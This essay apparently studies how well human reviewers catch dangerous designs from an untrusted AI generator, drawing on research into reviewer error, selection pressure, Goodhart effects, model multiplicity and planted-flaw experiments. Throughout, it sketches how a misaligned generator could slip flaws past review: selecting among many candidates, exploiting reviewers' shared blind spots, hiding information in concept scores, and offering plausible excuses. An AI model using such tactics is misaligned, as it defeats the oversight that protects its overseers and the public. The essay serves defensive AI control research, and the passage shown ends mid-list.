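Three reviewers, any of whom can reject a design, could replace the single review. If each misses 10% of dangerous designs and their misses are independent, all three miss the same dangerous design 0.1% of the time, which is a tenth of the original review's miss rate. A generator with 100 dangerous candidates then has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past all three. Fewer safe designs would pass too. If each reviewer independently accepts 90% of safe designs, only 73% get past all three.

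Suppose that 2% of dangerous candidates have flaws that none of the three reviewers can see, perhaps because they all learned from the same examples, and that each reviewer independently misses 10% of the rest. Together they miss 2.1%, so a generator that submits 100 dangerous candidates has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Adding seven reviewers with the same blind spot would reduce this chance only to 87%. Without the shared blind spot, ten reviewers would reduce it to one in a hundred million.

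| Dangerous candidates | One review that misses 1% | Three independent reviewers | Three reviewers with a 2% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 88% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | over 99.9% |

Reviewers can tend to miss the same flaws even if each reviewer has some chance of catching every flaw. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied a related safeguard, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. They proved that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time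 instead of 25% because they share the same condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

The extra 1% is small because 40% and 60% are close together. Suppose instead that each of the three reviewers misses 2% of the easier half of dangerous designs and 18% of the harder half. Each still misses 10% overall, but all three miss the same design 0.29% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 100 dangerous candidates passes all three is 25% instead of 10%. If the generator recognises the harder half and draws all 100 candidates from it, the chance rises to 44%.

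Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies between inputs in practice, so they tried several patterns. In one, programs failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and a few inputs were much harder than the rest. Five programs voting together cut failures about a hundredfold, but would have cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. Reaching one failure in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five under independence. In another pattern, some inputs caused most programs to fail, and no number of programs could bring failures below 5 in a million.

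Training all reviewers on the same planted flaws could make each reviewer better but also make their remaining errors overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar effect in software, where testing makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Only experiments can show how much real reviewers' errors overlap.

### Measuring the strength of selection

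Each bit of selection halves the number of dangerous candidates, so a review that rejects 99 of every 100 supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. A generator that can apply 6.6 bits of selection of its own completely cancels the review's effect.

Researchers usually measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a system's outputs with and without selection. They take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each output, then average these logarithms over the outputs the system produces with selection. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and one bit if every output the system still produces has become twice as likely.

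The simplest method of selection is *best-of-n*: draw *n* outputs at random, score them and keep the highest. To find its divergence, rank all possible outputs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The best of *n* ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection has therefore made an output at rank *u* nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and the average logarithm of this works out as

log n − (n − 1)/n

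in natural logarithms (divide by 0.693 for bits). Best-of-100 comes to 5.2 bits, about as strong as drawing at random from the top 2.7% of outputs. Best-of-500 comes to 7.5 bits. Doubling the number of candidates adds roughly one bit, so a generator can soon match a review's 6.6 bits if candidates are cheap to make.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper limit on the divergence, although several earlier papers had given it as exact. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the *n*, but it can be far too high when there are few possible scores. In the paper's example, a system has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, and the true divergence never exceeds one bit, even though the formula grows without limit as *n* increases.

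A review that only passes or fails designs is a similar case. If a generator with 100 dangerous candidates picks one that passes, if any do, the divergence is 3.3 bits instead of the formula's 5.2. With 500 candidates it is 6.5 bits, and it can't exceed 6.6 however many candidates there are, because finding a second passing design gains the generator nothing.

### Selecting on a score that contains errors

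Training often uses a graded score, such as a rating, and the generator can keep raising its score long after its designs would have passed review. How much this helps or harms depends largely on the errors in the score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the true value of an output plus an error, and examines what happens to the true value as selection for the score becomes extreme. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The result depends on the *tails* of the errors, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Human height has thin tails, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, while wealth has heavy tails, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

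Kwa and colleagues proved that harder selection raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and have thin tails. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. The selected outputs are then no better on average than outputs chosen at random, however high they score.

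Developers often try to prevent this by penalising KL divergence during training, so that the system stays close to its earlier behaviour. A small divergence limits how much can change when tails are thin. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that if true scores follow a bell curve, a divergence of *K* (calculated with natural logarithms) raises their average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For best-of-100, this limit is about 2.7 standard deviations. The same inequality limits how far selection can raise the average of any harm that follows a bell curve.

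Heavy tails remove this protection. Suppose a score is usually near zero but exceeds 1,000 once in a million outputs. A system that instead produces such outputs once in a hundred gains at least 10 points on average, at a divergence of 0.12 bits, which is less than the 0.28 bits for choosing the better of two outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy tails a system can reach any average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely doing something with an enormous score. If harm has heavy tails, then by the same reasoning a system can look almost unchanged and still cause a great deal of harm on average.

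Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that developers use to score text in place of human raters. The scores of random text and of text from a chatbot mostly looked thin-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

Thin tails alone suggested that stronger selection would not lower true quality, but an earlier experiment found that it could. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one scoring model in place of human judgement and selected outputs using models that imitated it imperfectly. As selection grew stronger, the first model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the imitations' errors were not independent of the true score.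 A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post with some of the same theorems, had called independence implausible because people worry about flawed measures precisely when those measures behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

Selection can greatly weaken a review if the size of the reviewer's errors is not independent of a design's true value, even when the errors have thin tails and average zero at every true value. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a reviewer scores designs perfectly if their true value is above 1 or below −1, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre designs in between. Among designs that score 5 or more, mediocre ones then outnumber those whose true value is that high by more than 10,000 to 1. Strong selection for high scores will mostly pick the kinds of design the reviewer is uncertain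 about.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases without assuming that the true value and the error are independent. If the two follow a joint bell curve and the true value varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the true value. In the other case, worse outputs tend to receive larger, heavy-tailed errors, and selection drives the true value down to its minimum. The true value can also fall under a joint bell curve if the errors vary more than the true value and tend to be higher for worse designs. With errors twice as variable as the true value and a correlation of −0.75, each extra point of score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point on average. Deliberate deception would create this kind of correlation, since a designer has the most reason to make a design look good when it is bad.

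In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy set out related conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes causes a catastrophe, although random or simple behaviour would be safe. In one example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would rarely write a change that anyone would accept, let alone one that caused serious damage. They also prove that an AI with the right limits on its capability can be safe and valuable under the same imperfect measure.

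### What reviewers can do about it

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained scoring models on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and found that the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the improvement achievable with a thousand comparisons would take roughly a trillion.

Developers can also select less aggressively. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the scores of each batch of answers to estimate whether to trust the highest score or choose more cautiously. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a variant of best-of-n that provably stops selection from exploiting the scorer's errors. Both methods change only how developers choose among outputs, so they offer no protection against a generator that has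 chosen what to produce before anyone sees a candidate.

Reviewers who expect this can raise the pass mark, but they will then reject more safe designs. How many more again depends on the tails of the score distributions. If the scores of safe and dangerous designs follow bell curves with the same spread, bringing the risk from 100 candidates back down to 1% would reduce the share of safe designs accepted from 90% to 46%. If the scores instead follow an exponential distribution, in which high values become rare more slowly, reviewers would accept fewer than 1% of safe designs.

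Honest designers could respond by submitting their best work too. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) analyses an evaluator who sees only the most favourable of several measurements and knows how many there were. Compared with seeing one random measurement, the evaluator judges more accurately if the errors follow a bell curve and less accurately if they are exponential. In the example here, if honest designers each submitted the highest-scoring of 100 safe candidates, nearly all their submissions would clear the raised mark with bell-curve scores, and about 60% would with exponential scores.

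The evaluator in that analysis knows how much selection there has been, and Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about it tends to be harmful. Reviewers may be unable to find out how many candidates a generator considered. If they set the passing mark to keep the risk at 1% for 100 dangerous candidates, and the generator has 500, the risk is about 5%.

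## Do readable designs leave the generator room to choose?

A generator with 100 dangerous candidates is far more likely to get one past a careful review than a generator with five. Reviewers might try to cut the number of candidates by accepting only designs simple enough to read in full. That would leave the generator no choice if only one simple design did the job well. But when researchers counted the good designs for one kind of artifact, small models that predict an outcome from a few facts, they usually found many.

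### Two rules for a fire alarm

Suppose a generator has to write the rule for a battery-powered fire alarm, and people will test the rule on 1,000 past records. It could submit either of these:

- **Smoke rule:** If there is smoke, sound the alarm. Otherwise stay silent.
- **Power rule:** If there is smoke and the building's power is on, sound the alarm. Otherwise stay silent.

| Situation | Records | Real fires | Smoke rule | Power rule |
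|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoke | 950 | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| Smoke, power on | 48 | 45 | Sounds | Sounds |
| Smoke, power off | 2 | 1 | Sounds | Silent |

Both rules give three false alarms while the power is on. During the two power cuts, the smoke rule gives one more false alarm and the power rule misses one fire. Each rule makes four mistakes, so both are 99.6% accurate, but the power rule leaves the building without an alarm whenever the power fails. The generator could offer a plausible excuse for the power rule, such as claiming that smoke sensors misread when the voltage drops.

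Most reviewers would question the power rule, because it is one line long and they know that fires happen during power cuts. They would be less likely to object if the condition were the ninth of twelve and concerned a situation they had never thought about, even though they could still read every word of it.

### How many good models are there?

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) estimated what share of all possible models belong to this set, using 38 datasets, a margin of five percentage points, and decision trees that reach an answer after seven yes-or-no questions. Even the shares it describes as large were around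 10⁻³⁷%.

The share is tiny mainly because the total number of trees is enormous, and it still leaves many good trees to choose from. A full tree of this depth ends in 128 yes-or-no answers. Only one of the 2¹²⁸ ways to fill them in, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%, gives the best answer everywhere. The measured share is therefore roughly what we would see if most choices of questions gave a good tree once the best answers were filled in. With 20 facts to ask about, there are about 10¹⁴⁹ ways to choose the questions, so a share of 10⁻³⁷% of all trees would still leave around 10¹⁴⁸ good ones.

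A tree with 128 answers is hard to read, so counts for smaller trees are more relevant. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents the first program that lists every good tree when each extra answer lowers a tree's score. In 46 seconds on a standard test problem, the program found about 100 million trees that scored within 10% of the best. Ordinary methods of producing many trees found about 20,000 at most, and most of those scored outside that range. Someone who trains a few thousand models and compares them may therefore badly underestimate how many alternatives exist.

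Many of the listed trees are the same rule with the questions in a different order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) merged these duplicates for trees that ask at most three questions before answering. The paper's COMPAS dataset records seven facts about each of 6,907 people and whether they were arrested within two years of leaving prison. It had 12,785 good trees on average, which merged into 2,135 different rules. A dataset on breast tumours had 4,657 different rules, and one on whether people would accept a coupon had only 55.

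Strict size limits clearly reduce the generator's choice. Under looser limits, Xin and colleagues' program found about a trillion good trees for COMPAS, duplicates included. But 2,135 rules is still a lot of choice for a model with three questions. If one in 20 were dangerous, the generator would have more than 100 dangerous candidates, although many might be small variations that pass or fail review together. These counts don't measure how many good models are dangerous, which depends on the job.

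Rudin and colleagues write in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that the equally good models in a Rashomon set can differ dramatically in their predictions for individuals, in fairness and in which facts they rely on. They welcome this because people can then choose a model that is fairer or easier to use. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), Heile, McTavish and colleagues describe a much faster way to list nearly all the good trees, and point out that a simple loop through the list can then find the best one for any second goal. A misaligned generator could run the same loop with a goal of its own. Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that someone can often find a simple, fair-looking model to stand in for an unfair one.

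The amount of choice also depends on how predictable the outcome is. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that good models tend to disagree more when outcomes are more random, as they are in medicine and criminal justice. People often ask for readable models in these fields, where a hidden bias can do serious harm. The researchers also found that a larger share of models is good when the models are simpler, because the number of bad trees grows much faster with depth than the number of good ones.

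### Equal scores, different behaviour

The fire-alarm records included two power cuts, but test data often contain no examples of the situations in which two models would behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data.

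Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images gave almost no indication of which copies would be more accurate on poor ones.

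Models that people can read have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two adjustable numbers, the rate *β* at which an infected person infects others and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early data can determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10 days, and also if *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2 days. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

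A generator trying to make people underreact could submit the milder forecast. Reviewers could understand the whole model, check it against every case so far and find nothing wrong. They would need outside evidence, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious, which epidemiologists use to deal with this problem.

D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 models that predict a person's eye pressure by adding up the effects of genetic variants. Many variants usually occur together, so the models could use different ones and still score about the same on British patients. Their accuracy varied much more on patients from other backgrounds, where it was only weakly correlated (0.135) with their accuracy on British patients.

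More recent systems show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition systems that differed only in their seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on familiar recordings, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. Three systems with a text-writing component four times as large differed by 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 points on the other collection. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) showed in simulations that variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

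Language models trained from different random seeds may vary less as they get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, so even when models mostly agree, training constrains them least on rare cases.

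Reviewers could try to measure how much choice a generator has by asking it for several solutions and comparing them. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested a version of this with programming tasks whose instructions were too vague to settle what the program should do. When language models were asked ten times for a program on one set of short tasks, all ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the vague instructions, depending on the model and test version. Ten matching programs therefore don't show that the instructions allowed only one behavior. A misaligned generator could also submit the same program ten times on purpose.

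The differences between seeds arose by chance, without anyone looking for models that would fail in a particular way. D'Amour and colleagues consider such experiments a conservative test, because retraining a model a few dozen times explores only some of the possibilities. A generator that searched deliberately could presumably find larger differences, if it could predict which situations would come up in use.

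### When a part does more than its name suggests

Reviewers can also require a model to reason through steps whose names people understand. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a picture on concepts such as "long beak" or "red wings", then predicts the species of bird from those scores. If the model makes a mistake, a reader can look for the wrong score, correct it and see whether the prediction changes. Segerie and Gédéon's daisy recogniser, which has separate detectors for petals and leaves, uses much the same idea.

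The scores can carry information that their names don't reveal, which researchers call *leakage*. Whether a beak is long is a yes-or-no question, so the true answer contains at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Training that rewards accuracy can lead the model to use the spare capacity. For example, it might distinguish two species by giving one 0.71 for "long beak" and the other 0.74, while a reader would take both to mean "probably yes".

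*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes two causes of leakage and credits both to earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. A score can contain information beyond its concept, and the final step can use concepts unrelated to the answer. One symptom is that a model predicts better from its own scores than anyone could from the true concepts. Another is that correcting a score by hand can make the prediction worse, because the correction removes the hidden information. Something similar may have happened when a component of Segerie and Gédéon's prototype learned the wrong task.

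Researchers can measure leakage if they know the true concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a standard formula for the leakage of a single concept,

(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

where *ĉ* is the model's score, *c* is the concept's true value and *y* is the correct final answer. *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and *H* measures the total uncertainty about the answer. Negative results count as zero.

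*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs, training each once. Average leakage per concept was about 5% for the standard design and 10% and 11% for two more elaborate ones. The fourth design scored only 0.2% because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the picture. Anyone who chose a model by leakage score alone would have picked this one, even though its concepts affected its answers the least.

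*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding every score to yes or no before the final step, which removes the extra decimal places as a route for information. Other routes may be harder to close. Some designs deliberately let information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that removing these routes can greatly reduce accuracy. Developers who want an accurate model therefore have a legitimate reason to leave open a route that a misaligned generator could also use.

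A long list of concepts can make the names almost meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers pictures that a computer has already turned into lists of numbers from which a simple formula can tell the classes apart. It proves that if there are about as many concepts as numbers in each list, even randomly chosen concepts will very probably preserve enough information to tell the classes apart this way. The model could then be accurate whatever its concepts were called. This is a particular worry when a language model writes the list, because it can easily supply hundreds of sensible-sounding names. The paper suggests splitting the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own concepts, so that many more random concepts would be needed to classify the pictures accurately.

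### Do people notice a mistake they can see?

Even without leakage, people have to notice what a readable model is doing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's arithmetic, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions almost always made the same predictions.

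One test used a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the model's arithmetic gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. They did worse on this apartment even though the people who saw the two-fact model's workings were the best at predicting its prices. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

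Two simple changes removed the effect. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and showing the arithmetic no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, showing it again made participants worse at correcting the price, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

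These participants were members of the public, paid $2.50 or less to estimate prices, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers did look for faults, and they could see from the visible arithmetic that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They designed the unusual apartments to exploit this, and they write that doing so would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. Readability seems to help people who are trying to break a model more than people who are trying to use it, which is encouraging for inspection if reviewers have the time and instructions to look for faults.

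### What a short design rules out

The case for simple designs is strongest when people can check every possible input. The fire alarm has two yes-or-no inputs, so it can face only four situations, and there are only 16 possible rules for it. Reviewers who went through all four would have to decide what should happen when there is smoke during a power cut, so they could not miss the power rule's flaw by failing to imagine that situation.

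Computers extend this to somewhat larger models. McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a standard logical formula, and two trees give the same answer in every case exactly when their formulas match. Reviewers who already have a tree they trust can find out for certain whether a new one ever gives a different answer. Two trees that each ask at most three questions before answering contain at most 14 different questions together. A computer can check all 16,384 combinations of answers to these questions and print every case in which the trees disagree.

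The number of cases doubles with each new yes-or-no input, reaching about a million for 20 inputs and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Someone also has to know the right answer when models disagree. For the epidemic model, an exhaustive comparison would show exactly how the two forecasts differ but not which one was right.

Requiring a very simple model often reduces accuracy only slightly. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that for most problems where the data fit in a table and outcomes are partly random, very small models do about as well as complicated ones. The requirement would reduce accuracy more on tasks such as recognising pictures, as it did for Segerie and Gédéon's prototype. A small model can also do only limited harm by itself. A program that controls machinery can do much more harm than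 a decision tree that predicts who will use a coupon, which can only be wrong or unfair about coupons.

If reviewers can list every good model, they can choose one themselves instead of leaving the choice to the generator. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends exact listing to decision trees that use continuous measurements, such as age or income, and finds it feasible on many datasets. Reviewers could pick a tree from the list at random or choose the one that behaves most sensibly in rare cases. This works for small trees built from facts that people already understand. But nobody can list every good program for running an electricity grid. If reviewers could do that, they would hardly need an untrusted AI to write one.

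## How well do reviewers find planted flaws?

In most experiments, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws, but a simple change to their instructions sometimes helped a lot.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted flaws since at least the 1990s. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average.

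The researchers tested whether reviewers find more errors when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 errors. One group didn't know it was in a study and did no better or worse than the others, so the reviewers who did know were probably not taking the task less seriously than real work.

Hiding the authors' names seemed to roughly halve the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although the margin of error just included no effect. Reviewers who knew the names seemed harsher, but they hadn't noticed more flaws.

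William Baxt and colleagues reported a similar test in the same year. They wrote a manuscript about a fictitious drug trial, put ten major errors in it and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68% failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues report a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. During the study, 607 reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

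These papers were easier to catch than most sabotage would be, because each contained nine major errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. That reviewer would miss all nine only about 5% of the time, but if a saboteur planted just one, the reviewer would miss it 71% of the time.

Some reviewers were much more thorough than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers that discusses the trial, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors reviewers found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to notice each error, chance would have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 1.4. Whether a saboteur succeeded would therefore depend partly on who reviewed the paper.

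How often reviewers catch an error also depends on the kind of error. Reviewers were best at noticing biased randomisation, in which a study doesn't assign patients to treatments fairly by chance. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it pointed this out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

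Training helped only a little. Some of the BMJ reviewers attended a course and others worked through a package at home. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* found one trial that measured error detection. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average, and untrained reviewers found 2.7, which Cochrane rates as low-certainty evidence. ASAPbio's summary of the BMJ trial says that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, and that trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection.

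It is unclear whether that extra strictness was an improvement. Every test paper deserved criticism, so the test could not measure how many sound papers the same reviewers would have rejected. A review that rejects everything would catch every saboteur, but it would be useless because it would also reject all the sound papers.

### Errors planted in code

A code reviewer has an advantage over someone reviewing a medical paper because the flaw may be in the code under review. The medical reviewer usually has to rely on the paper's account of what happened in the clinic.

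Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The code failed to check something that a user had typed in, and each participant saw one of two versions of this flaw:

- **Database flaw:** The program pasted the user's text directly into a command to its database, so an attacker could type a command of their own. This is called SQL injection, and textbooks use it as a standard example.
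- **Negative number:** The program accepted a negative amount where only a positive one made sense, which gave the user an unfair benefit.

Of the 80 people who saw the database flaw, 52 (65%) reported it. Of the other 66, only 14 (21%) reported the negative number, although the same kind of check would have prevented both flaws.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who hadn't found one to look again. Another 13 people found the database flaw and 7 found the negative number. Even after the warning, 60 people, or 41% of the total, missed the flaw.

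Some participants who missed the negative number said they had been concentrating on other aspects of the code, and some said they lacked the knowledge. Eight had found a different bug and assumed it was the vulnerability. Braz and colleagues had planted this bug, an ordinary programming mistake, to check that participants were making an effort. Their mistake shows that a warning can become less effective once a reviewer has found something that seems to explain it.

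The warning came with a second look at the code, so the extra time might have helped as much as the warning did. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by giving groups different instructions before a single review. All 150 developers saw code with the same two flaws. The code put sensitive information in an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

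Of the 33 developers who received no special instructions, one noticed the error message and seven noticed MD5. Another 41 were told only that the researchers were interested in security and what a vulnerability is. Of these, 19 noticed the error message and 25 noticed MD5.

| Planted flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Database flaw (2021) | 65% | 81% |
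| Negative number (2021) | 21% | 32% |
| Error message (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 21% | 61% |

The 2021 figures with a prompt include flaws that reviewers found at either look. The 2022 figures come from separate groups, so they are better evidence that the prompt itself caused the difference.

Two other groups in the 2022 experiment also received checklists, one based on a widely used security guide and one that the researchers wrote for this code and its flaws. Neither group did significantly better than the developers who had only been asked to think about security. Of the 41 people given the tailored list, 22 missed the error message.

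These results suggest that reviewers miss flaws for at least two reasons. Some could recognise a flaw but aren't looking for it, and a one-sentence instruction can fix that. Others see the flaw but don't know it is dangerous. One developer who had a checklist thought MD5 was "a good choice", and telling such a person to focus on security won't help much.

If developers missed flaws independently, a project would need about 150 of them without the instruction, or eight with it, to bring the chance that they all missed the error message below 1%. The larger number is very rough, since it depends on one person out of 33. But people who share a gap in their knowledge don't miss flaws independently, so even eight is probably too few.

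Developers seem to overestimate how often they think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed developers, 105 of whom worked on software where security mattered. When asked what they focus on during code review, only nine mentioned security. After security came up in the survey, 111 said they always consider it.

Hiring more experienced reviewers may not solve the problem. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation, describes an experiment in which 30 paid reviewers examined a program for managing website content. Their results varied widely and they were not very effective overall. Neither experience nor education predicted how well they did. In the 2021 experiment, people who often reviewed code, or who thought about security when writing their own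 code, were more likely to find the flaw. Reviewers' regular habits may matter more than their years in the job.

Evidence from real projects is more mixed than these experiments might suggest. Braz and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. It also cites work on Chromium, the basis of Google's web browser, that contradicts earlier findings that more reviews and more reviewers make software more secure. Reviewers can miss most flaws of a certain kind and still be useful, because the flaws they catch never reach users.

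The experiments also leave out much of what a serious inspection would include. The participants were volunteers who knew nothing about the project, and in 2021 their reward was a $5 donation to charity. In 2022 the researchers asked participants to assume the code had passed its tests. A team responsible for a power station's software would have more time and more at stake, and could run the program as well as read it. A separate study in the Berkeley dissertation found that reading code and attacking a running program from outside are complementary ways of finding flaws.

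These developers also did not review anything written by an AI. Braz and colleagues wrote the 2021 code themselves and had two senior developers check that it contained no unintended problems. AI-written changes can be much longer, and they arrive faster, so reviewers might well miss more in them.

### Missing what is in plain view

Experts can miss flaws that aren't subtle. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, the small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The last set of scans also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

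Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. People concentrating on one thing fail to see another, even when it is large and in front of them. It would explain some of the results with code. One developer had the line containing the database flaw on screen the whole time but found the flaw only after the warning. The developer wrote, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices".

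Telling reviewers what to look for can therefore help them find one kind of flaw but make them miss others. The radiologists missed the gorilla because they were focused on the task they had been given. In the 2021 code experiment, 76 of the 146 participants found the ordinary bug in their first review, but nobody reported it in the second, after the warning about a vulnerability. They may have thought the researchers no longer wanted to hear about ordinary bugs, or the warning may have drawn their attention elsewhere.

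The gorilla is limited evidence because it was harmless, had nothing to do with medicine, and was something radiologists had no reason to expect. A reviewer told to report anything strange might do better. Still, how people divide their attention can create blind spots, so reviewers can miss a flaw even when every part of a design is visible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly found that people using a readable model of apartment prices overlooked its plainly visible mistake.

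### Reviewers who expect sabotage

Most participants in these experiments were looking for honest mistakes. Electronic voting researchers have been more suspicious, because an insider could have a strong motive to tamper with the machines. Based on a project at Rice University, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Hack-a-Vote* that bugs were easy to introduce into a voting system and hard to detect in an audit.

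Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner tested reviewers who knew that they were facing an adversary. Yee had written Pvote, a voting program designed to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. For the test, the two researchers added a bug on purpose. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints Wagner's account of the conditions, which were unusually generous to the reviewers:

- They knew that at least one bug lay within a marked region of 100 lines.
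- They had a document setting out in detail why the original program was supposed to be secure.
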